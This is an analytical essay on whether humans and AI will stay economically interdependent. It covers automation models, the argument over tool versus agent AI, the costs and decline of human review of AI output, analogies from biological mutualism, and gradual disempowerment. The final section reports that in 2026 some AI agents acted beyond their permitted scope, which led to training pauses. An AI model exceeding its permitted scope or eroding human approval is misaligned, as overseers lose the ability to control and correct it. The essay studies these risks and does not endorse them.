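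Kemeny thought that people would keep the tasks that were too rare to be worth teaching to a computer. In Restrepo's paper, computers could do the tasks that people keep, but they have more valuable uses. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of a familiar argument about people and ants. Even if AI surpassed people as far as people surpass ants, it might still gain by leaving some work to people, because its time would have other uses.

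In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, just as the inspector could earn no more than the value of the machine time she saved. Labour's share of income approaches zero, although wages need not fall. Suppose wages have reached that value and total $10 trillion a year, and computers produce another $10 trillion. Labour then receives half of all income. If computers' output grows to $990 trillion and wages stay the same, labour receives 1 per cent. In Moravec's race between two economies, the human economy likewise becomes a tiny fraction of the total without shrinking.

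Bottlenecks therefore lead to opposite conclusions in the two models. In Korinek and Suh's, people are well paid as long as the work that only they can do holds back production. They also consider a different bottleneck, a fixed supply of a material such as a mineral, which leads to stagnation and a collapse in wages. In Restrepo's model, no human bottleneck remains. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise his result as the separation of economic growth from human labour. The partnership would then be what biologists call facultative for the machine economy, meaning that growth could continue without people, although they would still have jobs.

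### Customers who prefer people, and income without work

Some customers may want a person even when a machine is just as good. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and call such positions "nostalgic jobs". On a small scale, this happens in chess, where tournaments still pay people to play although engines have been stronger than every grandmaster for about twenty years.

These jobs support wages only if there are enough of them. In the economy in the table, work reserved for people would have to make up about 17 per cent of all tasks to keep wages near their peak. If it made up 9 per cent or less, wages would be no higher than under full automation. A society with more capital could manage with a smaller share. Smith imagines customers so rich that they don't mind paying $300 for a haircut. But they will pay it only if a machine's haircut is also expensive, or if they particularly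 want a human barber.

People could also live on income other than wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, the household owns the capital and supplies the labour, so its income rises from 1 to 11 even though its wages end where they began. Most real households own much less capital. If a separate group owned all of it, a 10 per cent tax on that group's income of 10 would raise 1, enough to double everyone else's income. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but that it reduces output by a growing share.

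People who lived on such a tax would be dependents, like the inhabitants of Moravec's nature preserve, and they would need to keep enough political influence to protect the tax. Smith himself worries about extreme inequality, and about AI one day owning its own means of production, so that its profits might no longer go to people.

### From giving advice to taking action

All these arguments assume that people and machines can do their tasks separately. When a person has to approve what a machine does, each waits for the other, which gives the machine's owner another reason to remove the person.

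In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI whose recommendations people would always have to approve. His *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued that a research organisation preparing for dangerously powerful AI had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. The argument, which is reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes both as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It ranks the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

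Karnofsky's proposal resembles Licklider's partnership, with the machine working out the options and the person judging them. He favored it for safety, because he thought a very capable tool could be extraordinarily useful and people could inspect its reasoning before anything happened. He did not claim that every developer would choose to build such a tool. If some built agents in a race for power, he thought the right response was security measures to stop them.

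He also allowed that people could stop reviewing some of a tool's requests for data once experience had shown that those steps worked. This is sensible, but a company could apply the same reasoning to one kind of decision after another, and so turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to do so.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push people towards agents. He pointed out that users generally want a result rather than advice. A driver uses a map to arrive somewhere, and would often prefer to arrive without driving. People also slow the machine down. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, a faster program can at most double the speed of decisions. Removing the overseer removes that limit. As the program improves, the overseer also loses the practice needed to judge its decisions,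 and may eventually introduce more mistakes than they correct.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a program can learn very little about gripping from a recording of its movements. A program that can try a movement, see what happens and adjust the next attempt will learn much faster. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to give advice, so with enough data the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

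This is a good reason to let machines act while they are learning, but not necessarily to let them act without permission afterwards. AlphaGo's millions of practice moves affected nothing outside the game. A company could train a program by trial and error in a simulation and still require a person to approve every payment it makes. The argument about speed is therefore a stronger reason than the argument about intelligence to doubt that the partnership will last.

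*Tools want to become agents* points out another way that advice can lead to action. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she has, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Branwen acknowledged that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. He also listed Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an argument that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents. By 2026 AI companies were selling both tools and agents, and had put great effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this effort to customer demand and good business sense, much as Branwen had predicted.

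### What it costs to wait for a person

Suppose an AI agent completes a job in 100 steps of two seconds each, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step.

| Human checks | Time for the job |
|---|---|
| none | 200 seconds |
| after every 20 steps | 350 seconds |
| after every step | 3,200 seconds |

Checking every step makes the job take 3,200 seconds instead of 200, or 16 times as long. The person accounts for nearly 94 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast machine would save only 200 seconds. The ratio grows as the machine gets faster. If each machine step took a fifth of a second, the unchecked job would take 20 seconds and the fully checked one 3,020, or 151 times as long.

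A company also has to consider the mistakes that nobody would otherwise catch. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, or an average of one in every ten jobs, and a checker who costs $60 an hour catches them all, at 50 cents a check. Checking every step costs $50 a job, or $500 for each mistake caught. Checking after every 20 steps costs $2.50 a job, or $25 for each mistake. Checking every step makes sense only if catching a mistake immediately, rather than up to 20 steps later, is worth more than the extra $475.

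An agent usually does not need to wait for a person to check a draft report, because it can go back and correct the draft. A payment or a deleted file, however, may be impossible to undo. It is therefore often best to let the agent work alone but make it wait for approval before any step it could not reverse. This gives people a more durable role than checking everything, but a much smaller one, and it requires somebody to know in advance which steps are dangerous. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen was not surprised, since he thought no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable if it had many people slowing down its programs.

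The calculation also overstates how well occasional checks work. A person who spends 30 seconds on one step may study it properly, but if she spends the same 30 seconds on 20 steps, she has 1.5 seconds for each and will probably miss more.

### Review at a company that tripled its output

Software companies provide the best evidence of how this works, because they keep records of who reviews what. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each completed.

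They succeeded in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. The company's total rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
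| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

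The company saw no obvious loss of quality, as the proportion of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed about the same or fell slightly. He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, some of which may take years to appear. The data therefore cannot show whether quality held up. If it did, many of the earlier human reviews may have been unnecessary, which would support Branwen. If it did not, the company removed people from the process before it knew what they contributed.

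The study is also a favourable case, because developers chose when to start using AI and the company paid for unlimited use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold rather than twofold. The gain was about 12 per cent in code from before 2022, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but about 44 per cent in newer code.

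The evidence from public software projects is less uniform. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of some 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. AI agents also wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the agents' work. People may have looked at some changes without commenting, so human oversight is probably more common than these figures suggest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most changes made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers who had little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members did.

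AI had a smaller effect in the AI projects of 224 organisations. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor rather than by change, so a few very productive people may account for it. "Fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, had their changes reviewed least often. Other people reviewed less than 30 per cent of these changes, but the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

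### Whether firms have replaced people

AI came to write most of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the number of people submitting code did not fall. Total output rose 3.1-fold and output per active developer about 2.1-fold, so the number of active developers must have risen by nearly half. Some of the additional developers may have been managers who had seldom written code before, since managers made the largest gains from AI. The company was also growing, and might have hired more people without AI.

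Other firms have tied employment decisions to AI. He and his colleagues cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which dismissed engineers who would not use AI tools, and Shopify, whose chief executive told staff to prove that AI could not do a job before asking for more people. Coinbase's engineers lost their jobs for refusing to work with AI, not because AI could work without them. Shopify's rule could reduce human work without dismissals, so its effect would be hard to see in a count of lost jobs.

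AI can also take over a task without taking over the job that contains it. Econlib, an economics website, cites research in which AI read chest X-rays better than radiologists, but radiologists still talk to patients, consult other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. The number of jobs then depends on demand. Suppose reading images takes 60 per cent of a radiologist's time and AI takes over all the reading. A hospital with 100 radiologists could do the same work with 40. If cheaper scans led doctors to order two and a half times as many, and each scan still needed as much of the radiologists' other work, the hospital would need all 100.

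## 2025 to 2026: whether mutual need keeps the partners together

A hospital keeps its radiologists as long as it needs the rest of their work. Kemeny expected this kind of need to keep his two species, people and computers, together permanently. Biologists have studied how partnerships between species last and end, and their findings only partly support his view.

### What keeps a mutualism going

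Bacteria in the roots of beans and peas turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy, so a mutant that took the food but converted no nitrogen should multiply faster than the rest. Sachs, Skophammer and Regus (2011), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, describe what stops such mutants from taking over.

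Shared reproduction is one safeguard. Some bacteria pass only from a host to its offspring, so they leave few descendants if they harm the host. This safeguard works less well when the two sides' interests differ even slightly. For example, *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that infects insects, passes to the next generation through females but not males, and some strains make their hosts produce more daughters.

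Most bacterial partners do not pass from parent to offspring. Each new host picks them up from its surroundings or from other hosts, and often takes in several strains at once. The host then has to reward the useful strains and punish the others, as beans and peas do, which requires keeping the strains apart. Biologists compared 124 stinkbug species and found that one such partnership had evolved only in those whose gut has small pockets where different strains can live separately.

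Partners may also stay together because one of them can no longer leave. Bacteria that always pass from a host to its offspring tend to lose genes, including those they would need to live outside the host, and rarely regain them. Often only the bacterium loses its independence. Sachs and his colleagues suspect that hosts do most to cause this one-sided dependence, because hosts gain most from it.

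Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, are the best-known example of a permanent union between organisms. Their ancestor was a free-living bacterium that joined another microbe, an archaeon, well over a billion years ago. Neither side could now survive alone, but the cell's nucleus, which descends from the archaeon, has nearly all the control. A human mitochondrion keeps only 37 genes, while the nucleus holds the instructions for more than a thousand proteins that the mitochondrion uses.

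### How partnerships in nature end

Sachs and his colleagues reconstructed the history of 350 species of bacteria and inferred 72 changes in how they lived, such as moving into a host. Only two were departures from mutualism, one to parasitism and the other to living alone. The team examined 14 partnerships more closely and found signs of breakdown in four. In all four, the bacteria had returned to independent life, and they were kinds that already spent much of their time outside a host. The record may miss some failures, since bacteria that began harming their hosts could soon have died out.

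Some moths have changed from partners into parasites. They descend from pollinators, but they do not pollinate the plants whose seeds their young eat.

The clearest case of a host giving up its partner comes from plants. Most land plants get some of their nutrients from fungi that live in their roots. Werner and colleagues found that seed plants had completely abandoned these fungi on about 25 separate occasions (*Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, 2018). The break was stable only if the plants had taken on other root microbes or had evolved another way to get nutrients, such as trapping and digesting insects.

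Need kept these plants and fungi together until the plants found a substitute for the fungi, which had not become any less effective. Alfvén's story follows the same pattern, with machines that do without people once they can get repairs and new computers another way.

Helpful bacteria seem rarely to turn into parasites, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that useful machines will. But most of the bacterial partnerships that broke down did so when a partner that could live alone began to, so there is less reason to expect that people and machines will stay together.

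### Copying, leaving and losing skills

A bacterium copies itself, but people decide which computers to build and which AI models to train and run. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, called this "symbiotic Lamarckian evolution", after Lamarck, the biologist who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. Engineers who find a better design for a car's brakes can likewise put it straight into the next model, without waiting for a random mutation. Farmer and Belin expected machines to gain control over their own design as they became intelligent enough to change it. By 2026 AI systems were helping to design their successors, but people still decided whether to build them.

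This gives people more control than a bean plant has over its bacteria. But people and AI assistants do not reproduce together, so if an assistant gives a family harmful advice, the company can go on selling it to everyone else. The company needs customers who keep paying, and they may keep paying for something that makes them lose sleep or money.

People can also leave a supplier, as when someone whose tax program makes a mistake buys a different one the next year. As with the stinkbugs, this works only if the customer can tell a good partner from a bad one. A person whose job applications go through screening programs at 50 companies may never learn which of them turned her down, or why. Leaving one supplier is also much easier than leaving AI altogether, especially if employers, banks and schools all expect people to use it. The machines' owners have a choice too, since they can replace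 workers with more machines.

Some evidence suggests that people are losing skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Doctors can also relearn a skill if somebody is left to teach them, whereas a mitochondrion cannot regain a lost gene. Meanwhile, machines are gaining abilities they used to need people for.

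If both trends continue, mutual need will become one-sided dependence. Suppose a mill sells all its flour to one bakery, and the bakery can get flour nowhere else. Each would be ruined if the other stopped trading, so each has a reason to offer fair terms. If the mill then finds ten other customers, the bakery still needs the mill, and their trade may continue for decades. But the mill can now raise its price or walk away, while the bakery still has no other supplier. Kemeny's view requires mutual need. One-sided dependence might last just as long, but the side that can leave would set the terms.

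### Whether people and AI could become one individual

In September 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that people and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. A human body is one, although its cells descend from cells that lived separately, and so is a honeybee colony.

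The opening of their paper, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes an AI system spread throughout society that advises people and passes information between them. Such a system could arise without anyone planning it, because competition could favour whatever system best coordinates people and keeps itself going. It would learn from people while shaping what they do. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what the two biologists regard as early signs. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and people who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to manage without it. In the finished union, people would supply bodies, energy and reproduction, and AI would be the centre for information. This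 resembles the bargain that Jastrow attributed to Kemeny, except that the two partners would evolve as one.

For selection to act on humans and AI as a unit, the unit has to reproduce, so families that do well with a certain AI must pass on both their genes and that AI. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggested that a society could ensure this by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and giving each child a copy of the software on the parents' devices. He called this kind of outside arrangement a scaffold and reported an experiment with bacteria that shows how one works.

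The experimenters put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both colours survived. Rainey expects that bacteria under such a rule would eventually evolve ways of staying together without it, but the experiment did not go that far.

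The red bacteria were in much the same position as the human-heavy economy in Moravec's race. The green bacteria did not need the red ones, which survived because the experimenters threw away the mixtures that had lost them. A law that requires human approval for certain decisions might protect people in the same way. But the experimenters were not part of the competition and lost nothing by slowing the green bacteria down, whereas a government that makes such a law has to compete with countries that do not.

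Inheritance through families would also be slow. If 1 per cent of families had a kind of AI that let them raise 10 per cent more children than other families, they would need 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, to become half the population. AI companies replace their models every year or so, and parents would presumably want the newest one for their children. Once families buy new models or copy their neighbours', a model's success no longer depends on how many children its users have. A family might still hand down its assistant's stored memories, but these would be only part of the system.

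*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) states the conditions more strictly. Today's language models change through retraining but do not have offspring. Rainey concludes that such systems can alter the conditions under which people evolve, and so prepare the way for a union, but that people and AI become a new individual only if the combination reproduces. The AI in the 2025 paper does not reproduce either, so the scenario that attracted the most attention lacks one of the necessary conditions.

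He also describes how the combination might reproduce without waiting for children to grow up. A company could store its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system, then copy the system to a new office that hires its own staff. The new office would resemble the old one much as offspring resemble a parent, and the market would favour companies that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey thinks such companies would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

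In every earlier union of this kind, the parts lost much of their independence. Hochberg does not see this as necessarily a threat, because such losses have led to more complex and stable forms of life. But stability benefits the whole, and a person may reasonably want more than to belong to something stable. Rainey is gloomier, warning that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Kemeny would then be right that the partnership was permanent, but people would have lost what he hoped it would give them.

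An evolutionary individual need not have a mind of its own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation would make a union of people and AI a single thinker as well. A beehive evolves as a unit although no bee knows what the whole hive is doing, and people in such a union might know equally little about what it is doing.

### Institutions that no longer need people

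People could lose their influence without merging with anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work and cooperation. That dependence means institutions have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. It is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

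In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy what they want mainly because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work instead, then by default money stops flowing to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Comparative advantage might leave people with jobs, but not with much of the economy's spending power.

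Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and staff. Suppose a government raises $80 billion of its $100 billion in annual revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike that stops half of that work for a year costs the government $40 billion. If taxes on AI companies later provide $90 billion of the revenue and taxes on work provide the rest, the same strike costs it $5 billion. The strikers have the same rights as before and may be just as determined, but the government can now afford to ignore them.

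Kulveit and colleagues apply the biology of mutualists and parasites to culture. Recipes and crafts spread because they help the people who adopt them. A destructive ideology can also spread, but in the past the damage was limited because the ideology needed living believers, and a community that it ruined usually lost out to other communities. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, an ideology could survive the ruin of every human community that held it.

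All of this can happen without any machine being hostile. Each company adopts AI because its competitors do, and companies that have grown rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising against laws that would slow them down. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend, because a perfectly obedient system will help its owner dismiss staff and lobby against a tax if asked.

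In the milder version of the argument, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero, as in Moravec's race. In the more severe version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this version from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. A tax on income from AI could prevent this, if people kept enough influence to protect the tax.

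Governments already look after many people whose labour they do not need, including pensioners and people too ill to work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that most pensioners once worked and have children who work and vote. Norway is a harder case because it remained a democracy with generous public services after it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969 and became much less dependent on taxing its citizens. It had strong institutions before the oil arrived, which suggests that well-established deliberate control can survive some loss of dependence. But Norway still needed its people to run the country, so it does not show what would happen if a government needed them for almost nothing.

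Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that people would notice the change and act together to stop it. They reply that people's means of stopping it would weaken at the same time. Workers who have lost their income have less money for campaigns, and the news they read may come from the systems they want to restrain. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that people will fail to act.

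*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this scenario and others like it assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stops before AI can do most work, institutions will still need people. But the scenario covers only what follows if AI replaces people, and even partial replacement means institutions lose less by ignoring them. The objection still matters for anyone who treats the outcome as a forecast.

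### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two leading AI companies paused some of their training and testing in 2026 after some AI agents acted beyond their permitted scope. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

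OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use in which they operate other software. According to an Associated Press report that month, it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release a new model to the public in October.

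These decisions show that people still controlled copying. They chose which models to train and whether to release them, even when this meant giving up time and probably money. This counts against the view that competition already forces every company to continue regardless of the danger. It counts less against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect companies that resist the pressure to lose out eventually, because a pause of a few weeks is too short to test that prediction.

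A small number of executives made the choice. Customers and voters had no direct say, so the pauses are better evidence of company control over the models than of public control. Competition had also affected the rules before the pauses. Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

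The pauses also had little effect on people who use AI, because they applied mainly to new models and to work inside the companies. Customers could keep using the models they already had, so the pauses did not show whether people could do without them. We would learn more if a company withdrew a system that many people already relied on. If an AI system does 5 per cent of a hospital's work, the staff could probably cover for it during a two-week pause. If it does 60 per cent and the hospital has let go the staff who used to do that work, the manager can still order a pause, but the hospital will have too few staff to treat its patients.
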